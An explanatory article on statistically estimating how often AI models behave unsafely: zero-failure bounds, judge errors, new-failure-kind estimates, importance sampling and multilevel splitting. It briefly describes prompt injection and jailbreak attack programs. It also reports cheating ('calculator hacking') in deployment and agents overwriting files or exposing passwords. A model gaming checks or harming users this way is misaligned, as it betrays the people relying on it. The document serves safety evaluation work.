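# Estimating the Chance That Some Input Makes a Model Behave Unsafely

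## What is being estimated

Developers test an AI model for safety by giving it inputs and checking what comes out, but they can check only a small fraction of the possible inputs. A tester might try ten thousand prompts on a chatbot, or send a simulated car through ten thousand traffic scenes, and see nothing dangerous. The tester then wants to know how likely it is that some untested input would trigger dangerous behaviour. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets for language models usually hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day.

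"The chance that some input makes a model behave unsafely" can mean four different quantities, and a test that settles one of them can leave the others unknown. We need a few definitions to tell them apart.

### The basic terms

The *input space* is the set of all inputs the tester counts as possible, such as every prompt of up to 200 tokens (words or pieces of words) or every sequence of wind gusts that could hit a drone in ten minutes of flight. The *unsafe region* is the set of all inputs in that space that trigger the unsafe behaviour. It may be one connected area, many small scattered ones, or empty. A *judge*, which can be a program, a second model or a person, decides whether a given output counts as unsafe.

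A judge that returns only pass or fail doesn't show how close a safe input came to failing. Where they can, testers therefore compute a *severity score* for each input, a number that rises as behaviour nears the unsafe threshold and is zero or above when the behaviour is unsafe. In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) use such a score for image classifiers. They subtract the network's rating for the right label from its highest rating for any wrong label, so the score crosses zero when the network starts to misclassify the image.

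Aviation has a good example with physical units. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe a rule that two aircraft must never be within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. At each moment there are two safety margins, and it is enough for one of them to be positive, so the larger one counts. The score takes the worst moment of the flight and flips the sign. Suppose the aircraft at that moment are 700 feet apart horizontally and 60 feet vertically. The margins are 200 and −40, and the severity score is −200, which is comfortably safe. At 450 and 80 feet the margins are −50 and −20, the score is +20, and the rule has failed. (Engineers in this field often use the opposite sign, so that low values mean danger.)

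The last term is the *input distribution*, which is either the stated rule for drawing test inputs or the rule a tester assumes inputs follow in use. When the two differ, a good test result may be weak evidence of safety in deployment.

### Four quantities

The *existence question* is whether the unsafe region contains any input. The answer is yes if there is even one, however improbable, and no otherwise.

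The *failure rate* is the probability that an input drawn from the input distribution lies in the unsafe region, which Webb and colleagues write as an integral over the input space. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) describes it as a long-run frequency, the value that the share of wrong responses approaches as the system receives more and more random inputs from the stated distribution. A model therefore has a separate failure rate for each input distribution, and a quoted rate is meaningless unless the distribution is also given.

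Another quantity is the chance that at least one of *n* inputs fails. If each input fails independently with probability *p*, then all *n* pass with probability (1−*p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one failure is 1−(1−*p*)^*n*. If *p* is one in a million, a test of 1,000 inputs has a 0.1% chance of showing a failure, and a day with a million queries has a 63% chance. People often replace this formula with *np*, which is a good approximation only when *np* is well below 1. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) make this mistake in a footnote in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, about this same case, where *np* equals 1. The average is one harmful output per day, but some days have two or three and others have none, so the chance of at least one on a given day is 63%.

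The formula also assumes that queries are drawn independently. If thousands of users copy the same prompt from a forum, their queries are closer to one draw than to thousands.

The fourth quantity is a person's *credence* that an unsafe input exists. Whether one exists is a fixed fact about the model, and credence measures how strongly the evidence supports its existence. Software engineers have worked with this idea for some time. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, distinguish a component that supports only a claim of reliability from one so simple and thoroughly analysed that a claim of "perfection" is plausible. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems*, define perfection as never failing in a specific operating environment.

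*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) calculates the probability that software fails on a random demand by multiplying the probability that it is faulty by the probability that it fails if faulty. If an assessor gives a 10% chance that a program has a fault, and thinks a faulty version would fail on one demand in 1,000, the result is one in 10,000. The program's true failure rate is either zero or one in 1,000, and the one in 10,000 is an average of the two, weighted by the assessor's credence in each. Anyone who reads such a figure needs to know whether it is a true failure rate or an average like this.

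Researchers disagree about whether to estimate how often a model fails or how badly it can do on a single input. Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, argue that for something like city driving it is trivial to show that failures exist, so it is more useful to know how often they happen and which kinds are most likely. Webb and colleagues take a similar view, since most applications have some acceptable level of risk. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, point out that a model with low average risk can still do arbitrarily badly on a particular input, so low average risk is not enough where a single catastrophic failure is unacceptable.

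The quantity to estimate depends largely on who picks the inputs. Ordinary road traffic produces dangerous scenes at some rate without anyone seeking them out. But someone who wants bomb-making instructions from a chatbot will search for prompts that work, and in that case the failure rate under everyday use is nearly irrelevant.

### An unsafe input with a failure rate of zero

An unsafe input can exist even when the failure rate is zero. Suppose inputs are drawn uniformly at random from the numbers between 0 and 1, and only 0.5 triggers the failure. The severity score could be −|*x* − 0.5|, which is zero, and so unsafe, at 0.5 and negative everywhere else. The chance that a draw lands in an interval of width *w* around 0.5 is *w*. The point 0.5 lies inside every such interval, however narrow, so its probability is zero, and random draws will, with probability 1, never find it.

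Webb and colleagues treat a failure rate of exactly zero as equivalent to passing formal verification, meaning a proof that no violation exists. A violation at a single point in a continuous space is an exception, because a random draw has zero chance of hitting it. But this exception holds only under narrow conditions. If the score varies continuously and is above zero at a point inside the space, it is also above zero in a small neighbourhood around that point, which a random draw can hit. Computers also store numbers to a finite precision, so even a "continuous" input is one of a huge number of separate values. The more common problem is a failure rate too small for any practical test to distinguish from zero.

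### Discrete and continuous inputs

Typed prompts are discrete. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 different prompts of exactly 100 tokens, which is finite but far too many to test. The puzzle of the single point cannot arise here, because any prompt the distribution can produce has a probability above zero. One unsafe prompt among them therefore makes the failure rate positive, even if it is only something like 10^−500.

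A language model, however, replaces each token with an *embedding*, a long list of numbers, and computes on those. The embeddings of real tokens are a finite set of points in a continuous space, and the model can also compute on the points in between. Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, fed such in-between inputs to several pretrained models and got meaningful answers. In one experiment, the researchers asked how many fruits were mentioned in a prompt containing the word "apple" four times. As they gradually reduced the weight of the "apple" tokens in the model's calculations, Llama 3's answer went from 4 to 3, 2 and then 1.

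The relevant input space depends on who supplies the input. A chat user can enter only the vectors that correspond to tokens, while someone who runs the model on their own hardware can feed it any vector. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) proves that many common network designs can produce any output from some input, but its theorem assumes that embeddings can be chosen freely and, as the paper notes, does not directly cover typed prompts.

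Nearly all the quantities that describe robots and driving systems are continuous, including their positions and speeds, the sensor errors and gusts that disturb them, and the steering angles and forces they apply.

### When the system acts over many steps

For a system that acts repeatedly, the unit to consider is a sequence of steps, not a single sensor reading. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) describes the problem as a loop. The system is in some state, receives an imperfect observation of it, and takes an action, which leads to a new state. At every step, a *disturbance* (a gust, a sensor error, another driver's swerve) can alter what the system observes, what it does or what happens next. One test case is a controller that keeps an inverted pendulum upright while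 random twisting forces push on it. The pendulum falls mostly when these forces keep pushing it the way it already leans.

The input is the whole sequence of disturbances, and the severity score applies to the whole run. With two disturbance values per step and 100 steps, one input is a point in a 200-dimensional space. The input distribution must also be defined step by step, because what can plausibly happen next depends on the system's current state. For a language-model agent that browses the web and runs commands, the input is likewise the opening instruction together with every page, file and error message it receives.

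Failure rates for such systems need a unit, because a chance of one in 100,000 per step is about 1% over a run of 1,000 independent steps.

### When the same prompt gives different answers

Language models usually pick each token at random, using probabilities that the network computes, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one try and a harmful answer on the next. Jones and colleagues use the term *elicitation probability* for the probability that a sampled answer to a given prompt shows the unsafe behaviour.

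The chance that a model answers a given request harmfully is often small but above zero, and testing a single answer can miss it. Angell and colleagues gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests from a benchmark called StrongREJECT, with no jailbreak wording added. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one answer per request, always taking its most probable next token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. After 10,000 random samples per request, 74.0% of the requests had drawn at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but the order reversed after 1,000 samples per request.

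Even rare errors by the judge matter at this scale. If it wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, then over 10,000 samples per request it would mark about 63% of requests as having a harmful answer even if none did. The Olmo result suggests the judge was more accurate than that, since evenly spread errors of more than about two in 100,000 would have marked more than the observed 17.9% of requests. Errors could still be more common on another model's answers.

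A model that samples from its full range of tokens gives every possible text some probability above zero. Every prompt could therefore in principle produce an unsafe answer, so the unsafe region is the whole space and the existence question is trivial. One solution is to include a prompt in the unsafe region only if its elicitation probability exceeds a threshold, such as one in 1,000. Jones and colleagues use thresholds of this kind to measure how common unsafe prompts are. Alternatively, the tester can treat the random numbers used in sampling as part of the input, so that the prompt and random numbers together determine the answer.

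The failure rate needs no adjustment, because it is the average elicitation probability over the input distribution. But models with the same failure rate can fail in different ways. For example, one model might always fail on one prompt in 1,000 and never on the rest, while another fails on every prompt once in 1,000 answers. Both have a failure rate of 0.1%, and a test with one answer per prompt cannot tell them apart. An attacker who finds a working prompt for the first model can use it every time and share it with others. With the second model, the attacker can send any prompt 1,000 times and have a 63% chance of at least one failure.

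### A ball in a cube

For example, suppose each input is a point in a cube with sides of length 1, and inputs are drawn uniformly from the cube. The only unsafe region is a ball of radius 0.1 that lies wholly inside the cube. The severity score is 0.1 minus the input's distance from the ball's centre, so the score is positive inside the ball and zero on its surface.

The cube can have any number of dimensions, one for each number in an input. Its volume is always 1, so the failure rate equals the volume of the ball. In *d* dimensions that volume is π^(*d*/2) × 0.1^*d* / Γ(*d*/2 + 1), where Γ is the gamma function. For even *d*, the denominator is the factorial of *d*/2. In ten dimensions, the failure rate is π⁵/120 × 10^−10, or about 2.6 in 10 billion.

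| Dimensions | Failure rate (share of the cube that is unsafe) | Chance that 1,000 random draws include an unsafe one |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.1% | practically certain |
| 3 | 0.42% | 98.5% |
| 5 | 0.0053% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 2.6 in 10 billion | 1 in 3.9 million |
| 100 | 2.4 × 10^−140 | 2.4 × 10^−137 |

The answer to the existence question is yes in every row, and the ball always spans a fifth of the cube along each axis. But a random point can land in the ball only if it falls within that fifth on every axis at once. In ten dimensions this happens about once in ten million draws, and even then the point usually lands in a corner of the surrounding box, outside the ball.

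Suppose the inputs come only from the box surrounding the ball, with sides of 0.2. In ten dimensions the failure rate rises to 0.25%, roughly ten million times higher, even though the model and the ball are the same. But 1,000 clean draws from the full ten-dimensional cube should barely change a tester's credence that a ball is there, since the draws would almost certainly have been clean with or without one.

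### Three families of method

Random search draws inputs independently from the input distribution and checks each one. It estimates how often failures happen, but struggles when they are rare. Adversarial optimisation uses earlier results or gradients to move towards unsafe inputs, and engineers who test vehicles and aircraft call much the same activity falsification. It can show that an unsafe input exists by finding one, but it can't show that none exists. In the ten-dimensional cube, a billion random draws would have less than one chance in four of hitting the ball. A search that follows the rising severity score goes straight to it, though real severity scores are rarely so helpful.

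A formal guarantee is a proof that covers every input in a stated region, tested or not. It is the only one of the three that can show that no unsafe input exists there. But Sinha and colleagues note that the tester needs access to the system's internals and a model of the system in a formal language. According to Corso and colleagues, such methods are also often hard to apply to large systems, because they have to consider every way the system could run.

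## Random search and what a run without failures shows

Random search is the simplest way to estimate a failure rate. The tester fixes an input distribution, draws inputs from it independently, runs the model on each one, and has a judge mark each output as safe or unsafe. The estimate is the number of failures divided by the number of draws. The distribution might be uniform over last month's conversations for a chatbot, or a statistical model of wind gusts for a drone.

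The count of failures is often zero. The estimated failure rate is then also zero, but this doesn't show that the model never fails. The tester can work out how high the failure rate could be without making a run with no failures surprising.

### The bound after zero failures

If the model fails on a share *p* of inputs, then *n* independent draws all pass with probability (1−*p*)^*n*. The tester picks a small probability, usually 5%, and finds the failure rate at which a clean run would be exactly that unlikely. Solving (1−*p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives

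*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the 95% upper confidence bound to AdvBench, a public list of 520 harmful requests. If a model refuses all 520, the bound on its failure rate is 0.57%, or about one in 174.

The bound is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small *p*, the logarithm of 1−*p* is close to −*p*. For 520 draws this gives 0.58%. Kaur traces this "rule of three" to a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons reading reports of operations with no complications, provided there were more than 30 patients.

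The 95% describes the test procedure. If the true failure rate were 0.57%, one tester in twenty would still see no failures in 520 prompts. The 95% does not mean that the rate has a 95% chance of being below 0.57%, because that probability also depends on what the tester believed beforehand. The guarantee also fails if the tester repeats the test until it shows no failures. A developer who ran 20 fresh tests of 520 prompts on an unchanged model with a failure rate of 0.57% would have a 64% chance of at least one test with no failures.

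When some draws fail, the *Clopper-Pearson* bound replaces the formula above. With *k* failures in *n* draws, the upper bound is the failure rate at which *k* or fewer failures would have a 5% chance. This is about 4.7/*n* with one failure and 6.3/*n* with two, so a single failure in 520 draws raises the bound from 0.57% to 0.91%. Published figures sometimes use a two-sided interval, which puts 2.5% in each tail. With no failures, its upper end is about 3.7/*n*, so readers need to know which interval was used. The method also gives a lower bound, but as *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out, that bound is zero when no draws fail.

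The same formula tells a tester how many draws to plan for. The table follows Kaur's calculations.

| True failure rate | Chance that 520 draws all pass | Chance that 10,000 draws all pass | Draws needed for a 95% chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | practically zero | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | practically zero | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 36.8% | 29,956 |
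| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 90.5% | 299,572 |

A tester needs about 95 draws for a 95% chance of hitting the unsafe ball in a two-dimensional cube, about 57,000 in five dimensions and about 12 billion in ten. The number of dimensions does not appear in the formula. It matters here only because the ball fills a smaller share of the cube as dimensions are added. If an unsafe region filled 1% of a thousand-dimensional space, 299 draws would give a 95% chance of hitting it.

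### What a clean run leaves open

A run without failures bounds the failure rate under the tested distribution, but it does not show that no unsafe input exists. Suppose a tester makes 10,000 draws from the ten-dimensional cube and sees no failures. The resulting upper bound of 0.03% is correct, since the true rate is more than a million times lower, but the cube still contains the unsafe ball. More draws lower the bound but never bring it to zero, so they cannot rule out a small enough unsafe region.

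*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) cites a strong claim by Hamlet and Taylor about fuzzers, programs that test software with many automatically generated inputs. They argue that however long a fuzzer runs without finding a vulnerability, the tester cannot report with any degree of confidence that none exists. Formal verification can find an unsafe input in a system that passed every random test.

### Very low failure rates

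Engineers of safety-critical software encountered the limits of failure-free tests decades ago. A commonly quoted requirement for civil aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) argues that this is not too strict. A system that just met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

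They then ask how much confidence a failure-free test can justify. They assume that failures occur at a constant average rate and that the observer has no prior opinion about that rate. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, the observer should assign a probability of *t*₀/(*t*₀+*t*) to another *t* hours without one. So after 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another 1,000 is 50% and the chance of another 9,000 is 10%. A 50% chance of a billion more failure-free hours requires a billion such hours first, or about 114,000 years.

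This agrees with the rule of three. The formula corresponds to an observer who starts by treating all failure rates as equally plausible and, after *t*₀ hours without a failure, is 95% confident that the rate is below 3/*t*₀ per hour. Someone with a more favourable prior can reach a stronger conclusion, but that conclusion then depends mostly on the prior. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of an observer who wants to claim a median time to failure of a million hours after testing for only a thousand. That observer essentially has to believe the claim before the test begins.

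Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculate how long a tester would wait, on average, to see one failure. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, the wait is about 10 billion hours, or more than a million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once reduces the wait to 114 years. Running the tests faster than real time helps when the system receives few inputs. A system that received one input a month and took a tenth of a second to process it would need 16 days of testing. But a flight controller handles ten or more inputs every second, so at that processing time its tests could not run faster than real time.

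Chatbots are somewhere in between, because a developer can run many prompts in parallel. The 300,000 draws needed to detect a failure rate of one in 100,000 are feasible for many kinds of test. But if a service answers a billion queries a day, and its developer wants 95% confidence that it fails less than once a day on average, the test needs three billion draws without a failure, equal to three days of the service's traffic.

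When developers fix each fault as it appears, the common faults show up early, so later ones take longer to find and fixing them improves the system less. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system repaired this way. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so failure-free testing from before the repair doesn't fully count as evidence about the repaired system. The same applies when a developer retrains a model on the failures that testing found.

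According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding safety level, but also describes very high reliability as very difficult to demonstrate this way.

### Prompts that resemble each other

All the numbers so far are for independent draws, but benchmarks often consist of a modest number of templates, each paraphrased many times. A model that refuses one paraphrase will probably refuse the others, so ten paraphrases provide less information than ten unrelated prompts.

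Statisticians measure the loss with the *design effect*, 1 + (*m*−1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of prompts per template and *ρ* is the correlation between the outcomes of two prompts from the same template. The correlation is usually between 0 (unrelated) and 1 (always the same). Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

Suppose 520 prompts come from 52 templates, ten from each, and *ρ* is 0.1. The design effect is 1.9, so the 520 prompts give about as much information as 274 independent ones, and the bound after a run without failures rises from 0.57% to 1.1%. If *ρ* were 1, the test would amount to 52 independent prompts and the bound would be 5.6%. Kaur cautions that putting an effective sample size into the formula for a run without failures is only a rough method, and prefers a beta-binomial model, which gives each template its own failure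 rate. In this example the beta-binomial bound is about 0.8%, which is higher than the 0.57% for independent prompts but shows that the rough method is too pessimistic here.

When a test finds failures, the problem is easy to see because the failures cluster in a few templates. A run without failures can't reveal this clustering, so the tester has to estimate *ρ* from other data, such as the severity scores or an earlier model's failures on some of the same prompts.

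### Test inputs unlike those in use

A run without failures does not bound the failure rate in deployment unless the tester also assumes something about how test inputs relate to real ones. Kaur gives the extreme case, in which all the unsafe inputs lie in a region where test inputs almost never fall but users' inputs almost always do.

One such *linking assumption* is that no input is more than *B* times as likely in use as in testing. The failure rate in use is then at most *B* times the rate in testing. With *B* = 10, a run of 520 without failures gives an upper bound of 5.7% on the failure rate in use. But if the test contains no prompts in Portuguese and some users write in Portuguese, no finite *B* exists, and this assumption gives no bound.

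Kaur compared AdvBench and a second public benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations. On a word-based similarity measure, benchmark prompts scored 0.18 against each other and 0.057 against the real queries. A neural measure of meaning gave 0.19 and 0.055. This gap is expected, because the benchmarks are lists of harmful requests and most people use chatbots for other things. A benchmark run without failures is therefore poor evidence about ordinary use. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could show whether the benchmarks resemble what real attackers type.

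Developers with access to real traffic can test on that instead. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) cut off past ChatGPT conversations after a user's message and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They measured how often the replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, then measured the same rates in real use after release. Among kinds whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, this replay correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual test uses prompts that made earlier models misbehave, and it covers only disallowed content, such as sexual material. On disallowed content, the usual test was right 54% of the time and the replay 92%.

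The replay predicted the rates themselves less well. For GPT-5.4, it did not beat the simple guess that every rate would match the previous model's. Its largest error was on a type of cheating that Williams and colleagues call "calculator hacking", which they expected in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies and found in 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of the large errors to differences between the test environment and the real product, such as how tools responded, and less to changes in what users asked. Because tool output is part of the input, a tester who copies the prompts exactly can still have the wrong input distribution.

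### False alarms and missed failures

Suppose a model gives an unsafe reply once in 100,000 replies. The judge flags every unsafe reply, but it also flags 0.1% of safe ones. In a million replies there are about 10 unsafe replies and 1,000 false alarms, so only about one flag in 100 is correct. The measured failure rate is 0.101%, about 100 times the true rate.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the general relation. If *θ* is the true failure rate, *q*₁ the share of unsafe answers that the judge catches, and *q*₀ the share of safe answers that it passes, then the share of flagged answers is

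*θq*₁ + (1−*θ*)(1−*q*₀).

A tester who knows *q*₁ and *q*₀ can solve this for *θ*, a step statisticians call the Rogan-Gladen correction. When failures are rare, the correction subtracts one small number from another of almost the same size. In this example the tester would need to know the false-alarm rate to within about 0.001 percentage points, which would take around 40 million answers already known to be safe. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) recommends concentrating the checking effort on safe answers for this reason.

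Having a person check every flag, about 1,010 answers here, takes much less work. A flagged rate that barely changes from one model to the next suggests that the tester is mostly measuring the judge rather than the models.

Checking the flags doesn't help with unsafe answers that the judge misses. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle customer transactions, the automated judge caught about 18% to 22% of the kinds of defect present. If a judge catches a fifth of failures, a run of 520 with no flags puts an upper bound of 2.9% on the true failure rate, five times the usual figure. If nobody has measured what share of failures the judge catches, a run with no flags provides no upper bound.

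### Repeated samples of one prompt

A model's answers to the same prompt can vary, so it makes sense that testers often sample several. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a single answer from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority verdict over 20 answers for only 92.5% of prompts. But it is a mistake to count repeated answers to one prompt as if each came from a different prompt.

Suppose a tester samples 50 answers to each of 100 prompts, and all 5,000 are safe. The tester can always use the rule of three with 100 draws, which gives a bound of 3%. Using 5,000 draws would give 0.06%, but a model that always fails on 2% of prompts and never on the others has a failure rate more than 30 times that, and it would still pass the test 13% of the time. To claim a bound below 3%, the tester needs evidence that answers to the same prompt fail more or less independently, and then the design effect applies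 with *m* = 50.

Kaur found a mixture of this kind in the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts, and four prompts led to at least one response that the judge rated more harmful than a standard refusal. That gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of such prompts. But the card did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so a reader can't work out how often a user would receive a harmful response.

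### The chance of a new kind of failure

Developers can fix or plan for the failures they have seen, so they may be more worried about kinds of failure that testing hasn't found. Ecologists have a similar problem when they survey a forest and want to estimate the chance that the next insect belongs to a new species. Böhme adapted their methods to software testing.

The basic tool is the *Good-Turing estimate*, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. It puts the chance that the next draw reveals a new kind at roughly *f*₁/*n*, where *n* is the number of draws so far and *f*₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once.

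For example, suppose a coding agent works through 2,000 test sessions and fails in 40 of them:

| Kind of failure | Sessions |
|---|---|
| Overwrote a user's file | 18 |
| Exposed a password | 8 |
| Installed the wrong package | 5 |
| Three other kinds, twice each | 6 |
| Three other kinds, once each | 3 |

Three kinds of failure appeared exactly once in the 2,000 sessions, so the estimated chance that the next session shows a new kind is 3/2,000, or 0.15%. This is the share of sessions whose failure would have been new to someone who had seen only the other 1,999. The overall failure rate is 2%, so most future failures should be of kinds the developer already knows about.

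Böhme ran a fuzzer on libjpeg-turbo, a widely used image library, and treated each distinct path through the program as a species. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had appeared exactly once, so the chance that the next input would reveal a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours it was about 8 in 10 million. A first crash would count as a new path, so these figures also estimate an upper limit on the chance that the next input exposes a crash. Böhme stresses that the estimates hold only for inputs the fuzzer could generate from its starting files.

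The estimate depends on how finely the tester divides failures into kinds. If every failure counts as its own kind, *f*₁ equals the number of failures, and the estimated chance of a new kind is just the failure rate. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, show the effect on data from motion sensors worn during everyday activities. Sorting the recordings by activity gave 14 categories, and adding sensor tilt and intensity of movement gave 78. The estimated share of real use that falls in poorly sampled categories rose with each refinement, although the recordings were the same.

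Good-Turing is also an estimate, not an upper bound. If no kind has appeared exactly once, it gives zero, which is no more believable than a failure rate of zero after a run without failures. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound that stays valid even if the developer checks it after every session and stops testing when it looks low enough.

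Their method resembles a gambler's series of bets that the chance of a new kind of failure is below some value *u*. The gambler starts with one dollar. In the simplest version, each session without a new kind of failure multiplies the gambler's money by 1+*u*, and each session with one multiplies it by *u*. If the chance is really *u* or higher, the bets don't favour the gambler, and the probability of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most 5%. So if the gambler reaches 20 dollars, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence that the chance is below *u*.

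For *u* = 0.5%, the gambler needs 601 sessions in a row without a new kind of failure to reach 20 dollars. A test with a fixed number of sessions would need 598, so the freedom to stop at any time adds only three sessions here. But a single new kind of failure would divide the gambler's money by 200. To soften such losses, Li and colleagues average over bets of different sizes that start at different times.

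Li and colleagues tried the method on about 5,000 real coding-agent sessions, whose failures they sorted into 538 kinds. The chance that the next session would reveal a new kind began at around 15% and fell slowly. On average it took 3,045 sessions to certify that this chance was below 10%. When an AI judge did most of the labelling and people checked only some sessions, the number of human labels needed fell to 896, but the number of sessions rose to 8,943. As they point out, their bound treats all failures as equal, so a remaining 1% chance could be the chance of an untidy file or of a deleted database.

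### Coverage of attack categories

Red teams, groups that try to make a model misbehave, often report "coverage", the number of categories of attack or harm they have dealt with. A coverage score does not estimate the chance of a new kind of failure. Suppose a red team tries one attack from each of 14 categories and reports full coverage. If none of the attacks succeeds, the bound on the model's failure rate would be 19% even if the attacks were independent random draws. If all 14 succeed, each in a different way, then *f*₁ and *n* are both 14 and the Good-Turing estimate is 100%, so the team should expect the next attack to reveal another new kind of failure.

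*Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) defines coverage more strictly. It combines 14 categories of harm with eight languages to make 112 cells, and counts a cell as covered if the attack program finds more than 1,000 distinct successful prompts in 10,000 attempts. If the program found 900 such prompts in every cell, coverage would be zero. Hu and colleagues say that higher coverage can mean either a better attack method or a less safe model. The score was made for comparing attack methods, and a low score is not evidence that a model rarely fails.

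Lists of categories can also be incomplete. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, study prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads. They note that there are about 10^250 possible attack texts of 50 tokens, and sort attacks into six classes according to how each one subverts the model. They hypothesize that these six classes cover the field, a claim that new attacks could refute. When they classified existing test sets, they found that widely used benchmarks for AI agents test only some of the ways to build an attack. In LLMail-Inject, a public contest where people could adapt their attacks as they went, contestants favoured methods that those benchmarks underrepresent.

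## Measuring failure rates too small for plain sampling

A developer who wants to show that a model fails less than once in a million inputs needs about three million random draws without a failure. Measuring a rate of one in a million to within about 10% takes around 100 million draws. Two techniques need fewer draws because they steer towards failures, then correct for the steering so that they still estimate the same failure rate as random sampling. Importance sampling draws from a distribution in which failures are common and gives each failure less weight. Multilevel splitting starts with ordinary draws and moves towards the worst inputs in stages, recording how rare each stage was.

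### Importance sampling

Suppose the input distribution gives an input *x* the probability *f*(*x*), and the tester draws from another distribution that gives it the probability *g*(*x*). After *n* draws, the estimated failure rate is

(1/*n*) × the sum over all draws of *u*(*x*) × *f*(*x*)/*g*(*x*),

where *u*(*x*) is 1 if the input is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. The ratio *f*(*x*)/*g*(*x*) is the *importance weight*. An unsafe input that is 1,000 times as likely in the test as in use counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate is right on average because the chance of drawing *x*, which is *g*(*x*), cancels the *g*(*x*) in the weight.

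If a tester already knew where the unsafe ball was in the ten-dimensional cube, they could draw only from the small box around it. The box fills 0.2^10 of the cube, or about one part in ten million, so each draw gets that weight. Of 10,000 draws, about 25 would hit the ball, and the estimate would be 25/10,000 × 0.2^10, or about 2.6 in 10 billion, which is correct. Plain sampling would need nearly 100 billion draws to hit the ball 25 times.

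Ideally, the tester would draw only unsafe inputs, in proportion to their probability in use. Every weight would then equal the failure rate, and a single draw would give the exact answer. But calculating the weights requires already knowing the failure rate. In practice the tester has to guess where the failures are, and a wrong guess can go unnoticed.

For example, suppose 0.1% of a chatbot's prompts are about dangerous chemicals. A tester who suspects that these prompts cause failures draws 5,000 of them and 5,000 other prompts. Each chemical prompt has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and each other prompt has a weight of 0.999/0.5, or about 2. If the chatbot fails on 20 chemical prompts and no others, the estimated failure rate is 20 × 0.002/10,000, or 4 in a million. Plain sampling would need about five million draws to find 20 such failures.

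Suppose the other prompts also fail, once in 100,000 times. The true failure rate is then about 14 in a million. But 95% of the time, 5,000 draws would include none of these failures, and the tester would still report about 4 in a million. The usual formula would put the error at about 22%, with no sign of a problem. In the other 5% of tests, a single failure with a weight of 2 would push the estimate above 200 in a million. The estimates would average out to the true rate over many tests, but almost every one would be far off. If the tester had drawn only chemical prompts, the estimate would be too low however many they drew.

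One safeguard against a bad guess is to take half the draws from the original input distribution. No weight can then exceed 2, so the test never needs more than about twice as many draws as plain sampling for the same precision. This still doesn't help find rare failures among inputs the tester did not think of.

### Multilevel splitting

Splitting doesn't require a guess about where the failures are, but it does require a severity score. With *N* inputs at a time, it works like this:

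1. Draw *N* inputs from the input distribution and score each one.
2. Keep the tenth with the highest scores. The lowest score among them becomes the *level*.
3. Copy the survivors at random until there are *N* inputs again.
4. Jiggle each copy many times. Each jiggle proposes a small random change, and the tester rejects it if the score would fall below the level. The tester also sometimes rejects changes that lead to less probable inputs, so that the copies keep to the input distribution.
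5. Repeat from step 2 until the level reaches zero. Then find the share of the current inputs that are unsafe.

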